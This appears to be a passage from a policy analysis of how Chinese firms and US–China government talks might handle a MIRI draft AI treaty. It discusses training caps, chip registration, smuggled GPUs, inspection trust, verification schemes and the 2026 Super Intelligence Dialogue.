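Chinese companies would face the same trade-offs. A developer that is behind could gain a lot if the leaders stopped, but it would have to stop too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the MIRI limit. Alibaba, like Microsoft, could keep renting out chips to run existing models, so a cap on training would hurt it less than a company that depends on training new ones.

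Huawei would probably object more than Nvidia to the MIRI draft's ban on research into better AI chips, because the ban would keep Huawei in second place. Nvidia would stay ahead but lose the improvements that persuade customers to replace their chips.

The chip register would create a particular problem in China. MIRI researchers think that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. A company that registered these chips by serial number could help American investigators trace its suppliers, but a company that hid them would break the treaty from the first day. An amnesty for past smuggling would give companies much less reason to hide the chips, but Congress might object.

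Foreign inspectors would also worry about the companies' ties to the state. A Chinese company can hardly refuse an order from the authorities to conceal a project, and a city that had subsidised a data centre might warn its operator of an inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of another treaty proposal, points out that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But American companies also do secret work for their government, and American states compete to attract data centres. The US government takes a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so it would have money at stake in an inspection of Nvidia.

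The critique suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a precedent, because IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. This shows that foreign inspectors can be useful even when a country's own regulators aren't independent. But the precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require China, as a nuclear power, to accept inspections. China could choose which plants to offer, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover the sites China least wanted to show.

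Chinese companies would have good reason to distrust American monitoring equipment. Their government questioned Nvidia over the H20 before any tracking law existed, and a device that can report a chip's location might also report other things. American companies would likewise distrust a monitor made by Huawei. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, concludes that a chip both sides trust is probably impossible, but that rivals can agree to physical inspections. It describes a scheme by a researcher named Cankaya that would use optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable so that a second party gets a copy of the signal. A splitter is simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine.

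Some Chinese experts want similar tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong supports tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, which the developer would not hold alone. Dong adds that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights. The proposal resembles the Oxford scheme, but one scholar's support does not commit the Chinese government or any Chinese company.

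### Whether the US-China talks have taken up verification

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

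None of these aims would require either side to inspect the other's companies. After the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this, and a promise about what happens inside a military command would be extremely hard to check. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

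Proposals for verification come mainly from outside the talks. IFP, an American research group, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that any such discussion is vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. A writer for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now, and proposes that the countries improve safety separately but in parallel. This would spare companies foreign inspectors and leaks, but give them little assurance about their rivals.

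The MIRI paper suggests a step between parallel efforts and inspections. Washington and Beijing would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would include what the systems can do and where the data centres are, but not model weights or algorithms. The two governments would also warn each other before very large training runs. Companies would have to supply most of this information, and neither government could yet check what the other reported.
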